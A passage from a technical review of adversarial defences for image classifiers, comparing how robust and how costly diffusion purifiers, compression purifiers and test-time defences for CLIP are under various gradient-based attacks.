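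When the attacker used exact gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.7%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, it was 24.0%, compared with 40.9% in the original paper and 28.1% under DiffAttack. The 24.0% figure comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is about four points.

Others who used checkpointing reached similar conclusions. Li and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a larger classifier, compared with the 71.3% Nie and colleagues had reported for the same setup. Doubling the number of EOT runs or attack steps made no real difference, so this attack seems to have reached its limit. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients and found that DiffPure and GDMP are less robust than their developers first claimed.

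### Why the figures are not fully comparable

The table follows DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 through these evaluations. All of them averaged gradients over 20 runs.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack steps | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 100 | 512 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 20-step copy | 200 | 512 | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Segment-wise, with added loss | 100 | 512 | 46.9% |
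| Du and colleagues, 2026, one purification | Exact | 100 | 510 | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, average of 50 | Exact | 100 | 510 | 42.8% |

Each figure comes from about 500 images and has a standard error of roughly two points, so the close agreement among the last four rows may be partly luck. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and purified its final images again, robust accuracy was 55.5% with one purification and 61.6% with 50. They attribute the gap to counting an image as broken the first time a random purification fails, even if most other purifications would succeed.

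DiffAttack's sample may also be smaller than stated. All six of its CIFAR-10 results against DiffPure are multiples of 1/64, which would be unlikely with the stated 512 images and three random seeds. If the attack ran on only 64 images, the standard error would be about six percentage points.

Small samples can give misleading estimates of robust accuracy. In a separate test, Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. Robust accuracy with one purification was 48%, 57% and 58%. Averaging 50 purifications narrowed the range to between 55% and 58%, still far above the 42% that the same kind of attack gave on 510 images. Averaging reduces the noise from the purifier but doesn't correct for an unusually easy set of images.

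On the full sample, averaging 50 purifications raised accuracy on clean images from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered robust accuracy by three percentage points. Averaging makes the defence more likely to return the label that most purifications lead to, which helps when that label is right and hurts when it is wrong. Under BPDA, a much weaker attack on this defence, averaging raised accuracy from 80.4% to 86.1%.

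An attacker can also exploit a defence that purifies only once by submitting the same image repeatedly. If an image fools the classifier in 10% of purifications, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both argue that testing a single purification hides this risk. *DiffBreak* concludes that diffusion purification "collapses" once an evaluation accounts for this risk. Averaging 50 purifications makes resubmission much less useful, but multiplies the defender's computation by 50.

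Both papers also give reasons to expect better attacks. According to *DiffHammer*, averaging gradients over all runs weakens an attack, so its own attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues prove that gradient attacks on a purified classifier mainly target the diffusion model and make it produce images that the classifier gets wrong. The denoiser is a neural network without adversarial training, so an attacker can very likely mislead it.

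### An energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps

If length alone protected a defence, one of the safest would be a purifier that predates DiffPure and takes 1,500 steps. It uses a network $U$ that gives low values, called energies, to natural-looking images. Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds some noise:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla_x U(x) + \eta z .$$

The defence's developers reported a robust accuracy of 54.9% under BPDA with EOT. Du and colleagues used exact gradients to attack a version of it and measured a robust accuracy of 7.8% with one purification and 6.1% with 50. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps, while checkpointing used a constant amount of memory.

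The result comes with an important qualification, because Du and colleagues had to change the network first. Differentiating one purification step gives

$$\frac{\partial x_{\text{new}}}{\partial x} = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla_x^2 U(x),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The original network used an activation function made of two straight lines, so its second derivative $\nabla_x^2 U$ is zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of every step is then just the identity, which is what BPDA had assumed all along. The exact gradient therefore gives the attacker no new information, even though the purifier does change the image.

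The 6.1% applies to a new network that Du and colleagues trained with a smooth activation function. Under BPDA, the smooth and original versions had similar robust accuracy (49.8% and 53.5%), which suggests that smoothing did not weaken the defence much. An attacker might be able to prepare images on a smooth copy and use them against the original, but the 6.1% result does not show that this would work.

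### More noise, or a denoiser trained on attacks

A defender can recover some of DiffPure's robustness by adding more noise. Li and colleagues varied the noise on CIFAR-10 while keeping the number of denoising steps at five, and attacked each setting with exact gradients:

| Noise level ($1000\,t^{*}$) | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 110 | 91.2% | 43.8% |
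| 120 | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 89.8% | 47.9% |
| 140 | 89.5% | 48.4% |
| 150 | 87.9% | 49.0% |

Over the whole range, accuracy rises by 6.8 points under attack and falls by 4.5 points on clean images. Many operators would reject this trade-off because most queries are harmless. On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose from 12.5% at a noise level of 50 to 28.1% at 150, then fell to 26.8% at 200.

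Li and colleagues tried to improve the exchange by training the denoiser on attacked images. An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict random noise $\epsilon$, so it has no reason to remove an attacker's perturbation $\epsilon_a$. Their method, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), trains the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict some of both:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon + c_t\,\epsilon_a - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big\|^2 .$$

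The training image $x_t$ contains random noise and the perturbation scaled by a factor $c_t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ does. Subtracting the network's prediction should then gradually remove the perturbation along with the noise. The perturbations come from three PGD steps through the denoiser and the classifier. Training starts from an existing diffusion model, takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

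With five denoising steps, ADBM raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 47.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.9%. DiffPure reaches the same robustness at a noise level of 130, where its clean accuracy is 89.8%. At equal robustness, ADBM's clean accuracy is therefore about two points higher, a useful but modest gain for a method that needs additional training.

Both purifiers remain well below adversarially trained static models of the same size, which kept 64% to 71% accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests. Purification compares better with them when the attack differs from the one used in training. The static models had trained only on perturbations with a limit at each pixel, and their accuracy fell to 8% to 12% when Li and colleagues instead limited the total change across all pixels. DiffPure kept 44.3% under the same attack and ADBM kept 49.6%. This is probably the best argument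 for diffusion purification, although the comparison leaves out static models trained against several kinds of perturbation.

In Lee and Kim's tests, putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2% at a noise level of 100 and to 53.0% at 200. With a weaker classifier, it fell from 55.3% to 54.0% and 51.5% at the same noise levels. Nie and colleagues had reported that such combinations improve robustness, but they had used the adjoint method to compute gradients.

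### Does an expensive attack protect the defender?

Some researchers count the attacker's computation as part of the protection. One diffusion purifier pushes each image along an "opposite adversarial path", away from the direction an attacker would choose. Its developers argue that an attack on it, at 18 minutes per image, takes too long to be practical. Athalye and colleagues rejected this kind of argument in 2018, but the ten seconds in their example is a much smaller obstacle.

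Suppose the defence takes $N$ denoising steps and the attacker uses $H$ EOT runs and $K$ attack steps. With checkpointing, each denoising step requires a forward pass, a repeated forward pass and a backward pass, so

$$\frac{\text{passes per attack}}{\text{passes per query}} \approx \frac{3NHK}{N} = 3HK .$$

For $H = 20$ and $K = 100$ the ratio is 6,000. $N$ cancels out because doubling the length of the defence doubles the computation for both the attacker and the defender. But the defender has to purify every query, so a service that purifies a million images a day does as much computation each day as about 167 attacks.

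Before checkpointing, a long denoising chain gave the defender an advantage because attackers couldn't compute exact gradients through a chain that didn't fit in memory. With checkpointing they can, at a moderate increase in running time. Li and colleagues also doubt that adding denoising steps to complicate an attack helps the defender. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 denoising steps and 41.4% with one.

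Randomness somewhat increases the attacker's work relative to the defender's. A 100-step PGD attack on a static model takes about 200 passes, or 200 times the work of answering one query. Against a random purifier, the ratio is 6,000, which is 30 times higher. The EOT runs account for a factor of 20, and recomputing activations accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5.

However, attackers can reduce the computation they need. In one example plotted by Du and colleagues, the attacker's loss stopped improving after about 20 of the 100 steps, and *DiffHammer* reports effective attacks within 10 to 30 steps. Attacking a shortened copy of DiffPure took Du and colleagues four minutes per image instead of 18 and still lowered accuracy to about 50%.

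An attacker may also be able to reuse the same adversarial images against several targets. Kang and colleagues generated images to attack DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, then tested them on two other classifiers behind the same purifier. Accuracy fell to 37.3% and 39.6%, not far above the 31.3% and 32.8% from attacking those two directly. Attackers could realistically know the purifier but not the classifier when defenders download public diffusion models.

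Attacks that ignore the purifier take the least compute and are much less effective. When Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on SVHN with perturbations computed on the undefended classifier, accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. Three attacks that query the defended model without using gradients left its accuracy at 92% or more, while the best static model in the comparison fell to between 67% and 80%. Part of this resistance may come from randomness, which makes the model's answers vary from one query to the next. The resistance still protects against attackers who lack the knowledge or hardware for a stronger attack.

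The computation can deter informed attackers too, if they need many images or have little time. Preparing 1,000 images at 18 minutes each would take twelve and a half days on one GPU, and the attack is far too slow for live video. The obstacle is small for a single image prepared in advance, which would cost 60 cents at a rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour. The computing time is a much bigger problem for researchers who want to check the defence, because they have to attack hundreds of images. At the same speed, a test on 510 images takes more than six days.

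## Can purification be made faster without losing robustness?

Purification can probably be made faster without losing robustness, but partly because the slow purifiers were less robust than their developers believed. Li and colleagues found that, with a sampler that adds no fresh noise, DiffPure was no more robust with 100 denoising steps than with one. Several groups have since cut purification to about a second per image, and some to a tenth of a second or less. Few of them tested their fast purifiers with attacks as strong as those others later used on DiffPure.

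### Taking fewer steps

The simplest way to speed up purification is to remove the noise in fewer, larger steps. *NADD* builds on EDM, a diffusion model design that needs fewer than 40 denoising steps, while older designs use up to 1,000. The NADD purifier cleans an ImageNet image in 29 steps, which take 1.08 seconds on an H100, a recent data-centre GPU.

The paper's advertised 47-fold speed-up is relative to gradual noise scheduling, the slowest method timed. That method took 46.98 seconds, so the speed-up is closer to 43-fold. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds on the same GPU, less than four times as long as NADD. A denoising step takes about 0.04 seconds in both, so the whole saving over DiffPure comes from using fewer steps. A second set of timings, with no GPU specified, is slower, at 1.2 seconds for ten steps on ImageNet and 24.7 seconds for 200. At that pace, 29 steps would take about 3.5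 seconds.

NADD also adds far more noise than DiffPure, which would normally destroy the picture. To preserve the content, it pulls the image back towards the input during the early part of the denoising. Its update rule can be rearranged as

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,x_{\text{denoised}} + w\,(x_a + u),$$

where $x_{\text{denoised}}$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, $x_a$ is the incoming image and $u$ is a random vector. With the CIFAR-10 settings $w$ is about 0.9, so each corrected step replaces roughly nine tenths of the image with a slightly altered copy of the input. This would explain why accuracy on clean images barely changed as the noise increased.

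The vector $u$ has a length between 0.75 and 1, which puts the target on a ring around the input. The ring is meant to be close enough to keep the class but too far away to rebuild the attack. It seems unlikely to do this by itself, because a perturbation at 8/255 can have a length of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and a random direction among 3,072 colour values hardly overlaps with it, so $x_a + u$ still contains almost the entire attack. The protection must depend on the last few steps, where NADD switches the pull off. When the pull stayed on to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero. GDMP's guidance towards the input had a similar effect.

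With the switch-off, NADD kept 59.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a fairly demanding attack, which used 200 PGD steps, gradients through the whole purifier and 20 EOT runs per step. This compares with 46.8% for DiffPure and 55.8% for gradual noise scheduling, whose figures come from attacks on shortened copies. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% for all three. This is the best evidence that a purifier can become faster and more robust at once. NADD is still less robust than the best static model of the same size in the comparison, which kept 63.4% under AutoAttack and 66.0% under PGD.

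*NADD* also claims that its 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 is a record for both purification and adversarial training. This was measured with AutoAttack, which is unreliable on randomised defences. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 71.1% under AutoAttack, almost 12 points higher than under plain PGD, so PGD might well give a lower figure on ImageNet too. The comparison also omits stronger static models. By 2024, adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-L, a larger classifier, had reached 57.7% and 59.6% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

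Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, shortened a purifier much further and placed it in front of a vision-language agent, a model that looks at a web page and chooses a product. The purifier they tested, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the regions the model attends to most. Cutting it from 200 steps to four network evaluations reduced the time to purify a page once from 45.57 to 1.05 seconds. Both versions lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points.

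The short version kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 attacked pages. Simple treatments such as JPEG compression kept at most 40.0% when Lin and colleagues chose settings that harmed clean pages no more than the purifier did. The attacker in this test knew the agent's model but not the purifier.

The time for one purification can also understate the total when the defence needs several. On photographs containing text, the short version lost 10.8 points of clean accuracy when Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of four purifications, but only 4.0 when they took a vote among 20. At 1.41 seconds each, 20 purifications take 28 seconds in sequence. Shrinking the page to 256 by 256 pixels first is faster still, at 0.29 seconds, but it makes small text illegible, and clean accuracy fell by 16.5 points on the web pages and 35.7 points on the text photographs.

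### Training one step to replace many

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to produce in one step what the original diffusion model, the teacher, produces in many. The most common version for purification uses a consistency model.

A deterministic sampler carries each noisy image along a fixed path to a clean one. Every point on the path therefore has the same endpoint, and the student $f$ should return that endpoint from wherever it starts:

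$$f(z_t, t) = f(z_{t'}, t') \quad \text{for any two times } t, t' \text{ on one path.}$$

Training does not need to run the whole path. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a clean image and add noise up to a time $t_{n+k}$.
2. Let the teacher denoise it a short way, to the time $t_n$.
3. Ask the student for the endpoint from both positions.
4. Change the student's weights so that its answer from the noisier position moves towards its answer from the cleaner one.

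At the clean end of the path, the student must return its input unchanged, so it cannot satisfy the training objective by producing the same output for every input. Training gradually extends the correct outputs from there to higher noise levels, until the student can turn a very noisy image into a clean one in a single pass.

Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, adapted this to purification. Their method, OSCP, distils the image generator Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture. An ordinary consistency model learns to remove random noise, so Lei and colleagues add an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ to the noise during training:

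$$z_t^{*} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon + \delta),$$

where $z$ is the compressed clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. At inference, OSCP also gives the network a line drawing of the input, made by a standard edge detector, to help it keep the shapes in place.

OSCP purifies a 512-by-512-pixel image in about 0.1 seconds on a GPU that the paper lists as an NVIDIA F40. DiffPure takes about 27 seconds for the same image with 100 steps. OSCP's time does not depend on the amount of noise. When Lei and colleagues raised the noise level from 20 to 250 on the usual scale of 1,000, robust accuracy in one test rose from 43.4% to 68.4% and clean accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.6%.

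OSCP's main result is 74.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 77.6% on clean images. But the attacker computed the perturbations on the classifier alone. DiffPure kept 73.0% in the same test, although Du and colleagues had reduced it to 24.0% at the same budget with exact gradients. The test therefore overstates DiffPure's robustness by almost 50 points and is weak evidence of OSCP's.

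Lei and colleagues also ran Diff-PGD, an attack aimed at diffusion purifiers, for ten steps at 8/255. OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy and DiffPure 53.8%. This attack must also be weak, since it left DiffPure with more than twice the accuracy that an attack using exact gradients did at half the budget.

Lei and colleagues did not average gradients over the purifier's noise, reasoning that a consistency model is deterministic. The network is deterministic, but OSCP adds random noise to the image before the network processes it, so the complete purifier is random unless the defender fixes the random seed, as they did in their experiments. A fixed seed is a poor assumption for a deployed defence, because an attacker who learns the seed faces no randomness.

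Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025) changed how the perturbation enters the training in *DBLP* and replaced the line drawing with one that combines edges at several scales. They report about 0.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 for OSCP and 53 for DiffPure. Their times for OSCP and DiffPure are several times longer than those Lei and colleagues measured, so their hardware or settings must have been slower. DBLP is four times as fast as OSCP on their timings, but OSCP would be faster if each method's time were taken from its own paper.

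DBLP's accuracy on ImageNet was 78.2% on clean images and 75.6% under PGD at 4/255. One would expect such a small drop if the attack ignored the purifier. Huang and colleagues list this result beside the 42.2% for gradual noise scheduling, which faced an attack that took the purifier into account, so the comparison is very uneven. Under Diff-PGD at 8/255, DBLP was 63.0% accurate.

Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result for DBLP, 58.4% at 8/255, is harder to dismiss because the figures they list beside it for DiffPure and ADBM match those from Li and colleagues' exact-gradient attacks. If DBLP faced an equally strong attack, it is about as robust as NADD and uses a fraction of the steps, but Huang and colleagues give too few details of the attack to tell whether it did.

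Distillation moves some of the computation from inference to training. For both purifiers, training was modest, at 20,000 updates of four images each, because it changed only a small set of added weights. Training a high-quality one-step generator can require much more computation. *ROAD* (2026), which studies image generation rather than purification, reports that the strongest one-step generators often need a second network of similar size during training, and it proposes a simpler recipe with a single loss.

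### A straighter path for video

Purifying video takes even more computation, because the network has to process many frames together. *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the diffusion model with flow matching, which learns a more direct route from a corrupted input to a clean one.

They first overwrite a random part of the video with noise, to break up the perturbation. Call the result $x_0$ and the clean video $x_1$. Training mixes the two in varying proportions,

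$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and teaches a network to predict the direction of travel, $x_1 - x_0$. This direction is the same at every point on the line, so a perfect prediction would reach the clean video in one step. In practice many clean videos are compatible with a damaged one. The network predicts something like their average and has to correct its course as it goes, so FMVP takes between 10 and 20 steps.

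On an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, FMVP took 1.44 seconds per video with ten steps and 2.88 with 20. DiffPure took 35.91 seconds with step-by-step denoising and 3.62 with DDIM, a faster sampler. Switching DiffPure to DDIM therefore gives most of FMVP's speedup over the original, and FMVP's new generator adds a further factor of 2.5 at best. FMVP also had higher robust accuracy with ten or twelve steps than with 20.

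Unlike most developers of fast purifiers, Tang and colleagues test against a strong attack designed by others, DiffHammer. The table gives average robust accuracy on two datasets of human-action clips, at 8/255. This accuracy is the share of successfully attacked clips that the purifier restores, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for images.

| Purifier | Seconds per video | PGD | DiffHammer |
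|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, step by step | 35.91 | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| DiffPure with DDIM | 3.62 | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| FMVP, trained on PGD examples | 1.44–2.88 | 87.5% | 22.0% |
| FMVP, trained on random noise | 1.44–2.88 | 83.5% | 32.0% |

The faster purifiers did better under both attacks, so their speed did not reduce robustness here. But even the best of them failed on about two thirds of the clips under DiffHammer. The version trained on PGD examples did best on the ordinary test but not on the harder one, probably because it had learned to remove only one kind of perturbation.

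### Compressing the image

The fastest seriously tested purifier has no denoising loop. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, ran each image through CRDR, a neural network for image compression. One pass through an encoder reduces the image to a compact description, and one pass through a decoder rebuilds it. CRDR's training balances the size of the description, the difference from the original and the realism of the result. At a high realism setting, the decoder generates plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what the encoder discarded.

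On an RTX 3090, an older consumer GPU, CRDR took 1.5 seconds for 100 ImageNet images and the classifier took another 0.5, so inference took four times as long with the defence. Gradual noise scheduling took more than an hour for the same 100 images, over 7,200 times as long as the classifier alone.

Räber and colleagues describe CRDR's robustness as comparable to that of diffusion, with 35.9% at 4/255 against 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for gradual noise scheduling. The 35.9% comes from an attack with only ten steps. They also ran longer attacks on 5,000 of the images, and accuracy fell sharply:

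| PGD steps | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% |

The decline had almost stopped by 400 steps at 4/255, so 19.2% is probably close to the limit of this attack. Realism seems to help, since the same compressor at a low realism setting kept only 7.7%.

DiffPure's 24.0% under exact gradients is a fairer comparison than its 38.7%. The 24.0% was measured on only 100 images, so it is barely distinguishable from CRDR's 19.2%. But CRDR may be weaker than the slowest diffusion method. Räber and colleagues still measured about 20% accuracy in a small test of gradual noise scheduling at 8/255.

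CRDR greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. The same classifier scored 62% with CRDR and 79% with a compressor that alters the picture less. Static models offer a better trade-off. One in Räber and colleagues' own comparison has 62.4% clean and 33.2% robust accuracy with no extra computation at inference. When they put CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust models from *RobustBench*, accuracy fell for every one.

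### Is a short purifier easier to attack?

A short purifier certainly takes fewer computational resources to attack, since differentiating through one network pass needs little memory and no checkpointing. A lower robust accuracy for a short purifier can therefore result from a proper evaluation rather than from weaker robustness.

Even a single-pass purifier can have gradients that are useless to an attacker. Räber and colleagues also tested Hyperprior, another single-pass compressor. Its accuracy at 4/255 was 78.8% under PGD with exact gradients, almost the same as on clean images. Replacing the gradients with random numbers made no difference to the attack, so the gradients carried no useful information. When they trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

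The opposite mistake is to use an approximation where exact gradients would work. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so BPDA's identity approximation is poor. NADD's accuracy was 85.2% under BPDA but 59.5% under an attack using gradients through the whole purifier.

The table compares an easier test of each purifier with the hardest one its developers report. FMVP is the version trained on random noise.

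| Purifier | Time per input | Clean accuracy | Easier test | Hardest reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 s at ten steps | 90.2% | 85.2%, BPDA at 8/255 | 59.5%, PGD through the purifier at 8/255 |
| NADD, ImageNet | 1.08 s, H100 | 76.2% | – | 44.2%, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
| OSCP, ImageNet | 0.1 s, F40 | 77.6% | 74.2%, AutoAttack on the classifier at 4/255 | 59.0%, Diff-PGD at 8/255 |
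| DBLP, ImageNet | 0.2 s | 78.2% | 75.6%, PGD at 4/255 | 63.0%, Diff-PGD at 8/255 |
| FMVP, video | 1.44–2.88 s, RTX 4090 | 95.0% | 83.5%, PGD at 8/255 | 32.0%, DiffHammer at 8/255 |
| CRDR, ImageNet | 0.015 s, RTX 3090 | 62% | 59.8%, PGD on the classifier at 4/255 | 19.2%, 400-step PGD through the purifier at 4/255 |

CRDR's results give reason to doubt that the two distilled purifiers, OSCP and DBLP, are as robust as they appear. When the attacker ignored the compressor, CRDR's accuracy fell only 2 points from the clean figure, a smaller drop than OSCP's in a similar test. A long attack through the compressor lowered it by another 40 points. OSCP and DBLP might hold up better because both trained on adversarial perturbations, but neither Lei and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report an ImageNet test that would show whether they do.

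NADD's CIFAR-10 result is better supported, though *NADD* leaves attacks tailored to its noise and correction steps to future work. An obvious one to try would concentrate on the steps after the correction stops. The ImageNet evaluation still needs a test against PGD with gradients through the purifier.

These tests are now practical, at least for the one-step purifiers. If a forward and backward pass through OSCP takes 0.2 seconds, an attack with 100 steps and 20 EOT runs would take about seven minutes per image. A test on 500 images would take a little over two days on one GPU, or less if the GPU can process several runs together.

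## What do test-time defences for CLIP cost, and which attacks do they stop?

Most of the newest test-time defences protect CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which OpenAI trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). To classify an image $x$, the user writes a short text $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text is closest to the image:

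$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_c)\big).$$

The classes can be anything the user can describe, and CLIP needs no training on them. Its image encoder is also part of other systems, such as LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, so a weakness in CLIP can affect them too.

CLIP is very easy to fool. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Nie group that introduced DiffPure) attacked it on 16 datasets using ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Its average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 1.0%. Retraining CLIP on adversarial examples is one defence, but it damages the broad competence that makes CLIP useful. In the same tests, two adversarially fine-tuned versions were 13.5 and 20 points less accurate on clean images. A test-time defence can leave the weights unchanged.

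### From prompt tuning to counterattacks

R-TPT, short for robust test-time prompt tuning, adjusts the text instead of the image. It makes several altered copies $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of the image and takes gradient steps on a learnable prompt $t$, which forms part of every class description. The aim is to make CLIP more confident about each copy:

$$\min_{t} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p_t(\cdot \mid x_i)\big),$$

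where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. R-TPT then averages the predictions, with more weight on the copies that seem reliable. A new prompt changes the embedding of every class, so each step has to run the text encoder on all the class descriptions again.

Prompt tuning adds almost nothing to R-TPT's robustness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested the parts of R-TPT separately on eight datasets, using 100 PGD steps at 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 55.1% with plain averaging over the altered copies, 61.6% with weighted averaging, and 61.9% when prompt tuning was added to weighted averaging. An operator could leave out the tuning, which is the part that needs gradients, and keep nearly all of the protection.

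TTC, the test-time counterattack (2025), changes the image. It uses PGD to move the embedding as far as possible from that of the incoming image:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{ca}}} \; \big\| f(x+\delta) - f(x) \big\|_2 ,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{ca}}$ is the counterattack's own budget. Like the hedge defence, TTC perturbs the image without knowing the right answer. If an attacker has moved the embedding to the wrong place, leaving that place is likely to help.

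The counterattack reduces accuracy on clean images, which fell from 76.1% to 21.3% when Malik and colleagues applied it to every image. TTC therefore needs a gate, a test that takes little compute and decides whether an image receives the defence. The gate adds weak random noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves, because the embeddings of attacked images tend to move slightly less than those of clean ones. With this gate, clean accuracy was 61.7%, 14 points below undefended CLIP.

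Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, extended TTC to several views of the image. Their method, MAC, works as follows:

1. Make one altered copy of the image with a slight rotation, shift and change of scale, and sometimes blur, noise or a colour change. This gives two views.
2. Run four steps of TTC's counterattack on each view, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Alter each view once more and measure how far its embedding moves, relative to the embedding's length. Call this distance $d$.
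4. Multiply each counterattack by the weight $w = \sigma\big((d-0.7)/0.01\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and add it to its view.
5. Average the class scores of the two views.

The weighting, which Kim and Um call "soft", is close to an on-off switch, since $w$ is below 1% at $d=0.65$ and above 99% at $d=0.75$. Removing the geometric change in steps 1 and 3 reduced robust accuracy from 45.2% to 6.0%, possibly because $d$ then rarely reached 0.7 and the counterattack stayed off.

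TTC pushes the embedding away from the received one but gives it nowhere in particular to go. CSR, the method of Nie and colleagues, adds a destination. It blurs the image with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and uses the blurred version $x_{\text{low}}$ as a guide:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \; \underbrace{\cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{low}})\big)}_{\text{towards the blurred image}} - \underbrace{\cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)}_{\text{away from the received one}} .$$

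CSR is based on the idea that blurring removes more of the attack than of the picture. On four versions of CLIP, about 90% or more of the attacker's gradient lay in the medium and fine detail. Blurring also removes detail that CLIP needs, so classifying the blurred image directly gave only 34.5% accuracy under the attack at 1/255, against 58.1% for CSR. Both parts of CSR's objective contribute. On the general object datasets, robust accuracy was 69.8% with both parts, 51.6% with only the pull towards the blurred image, and 44.7% with only the push away.

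### Why TTC slows CLIP by 1.3 times or by 10

Two of the papers timed TTC and R-TPT and reached very different slowdowns.

| Method | Time, Kim and Um | Slowdown | Memory, Kim and Um | Time, Nie and colleagues, 2026 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 ms | 1× | 0.18 GB | 3.4 ms | 1× |
| TTC | 80 ms | 1.3× | 0.25 GB | 34 ms | 10× |
| MAC | 140 ms | 2.3× | 0.27 GB | – | – |
| R-TPT | 6,730 ms | 112× | 1.89 GB | 176 ms | 52× |
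| CSR, clean image | – | – | – | 4.2 ms | 1.2× |
| CSR, attacked image | – | – | – | 26.2 ms | 7.8× |

TTC added a similar amount of time in both tests, about 20 ms in one and 31 ms in the other. The relative slowdowns differ mainly because undefended CLIP took 60 ms per image in Kim and Um's test and 3.4 ms in Nie and colleagues' test.

Most of Kim and Um's 60 ms was probably spent on work outside the network, such as loading and preparing images. Batching doesn't explain the difference, because they processed 128 images at a time on an A100, which should reduce the time per image. Nie and colleagues used an RTX 4090 and don't state a batch size. Kim and Um also used a smaller version of CLIP, which should be faster because it divides the image into a quarter as many patches.

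MAC's own timing supports the same conclusion. MAC takes about 22 passes per image, eight of them backward, so it should slow CLIP by a factor of around 20, not 2.3. The 80 ms it adds is roughly 4 ms for each of the 21 extra passes. At that rate, CLIP's single pass would take only 4 of the original 60 ms. Relative to those 4 ms, TTC's slowdown would be about sixfold, much closer to the tenfold slowdown that Nie and colleagues measured. The smaller figure may still be more relevant to someone whose system already spends 60 ms loading each image, but it depends on that loading time and so doesn't measure the defence alone.

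Batching probably affects how long R-TPT takes. R-TPT tunes a separate prompt for every image, so in Kim and Um's test it had to process images one at a time, while TTC processed 128 at once. R-TPT took 84 times as long as TTC in that test, but only five times as long in the test by Nie and colleagues. It also used seven times as much memory as MAC, probably because tuning the prompt requires storing the text encoder's activations.

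### Running the defence only on suspicious images

CSR is fast on clean images because it usually doesn't correct them. It compares the embeddings of the image and a blurred copy, and runs the correction only if their cosine similarity is below 0.85. Blurring changes an attacked image's embedding much more than a clean image's.

The check takes one extra forward pass. This added only 0.8 ms, probably because the GPU can process the image and its blurred copy together. A flagged image needs about seven more passes in sequence, for three gradient steps and a final classification. These took 22.0 ms, or 3.1 ms per pass. (One of the three steps may be wasted. In the published pseudocode, CSR returns the best image it has evaluated, but it never evaluates the image that the third step produces.)

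If an attacker has perturbed a share $p$ of the images, the mean time per image is

$$4.2\,(1-p) + 26.2\,p \;=\; 4.2 + 22.0\,p \;\text{ ms}.$$

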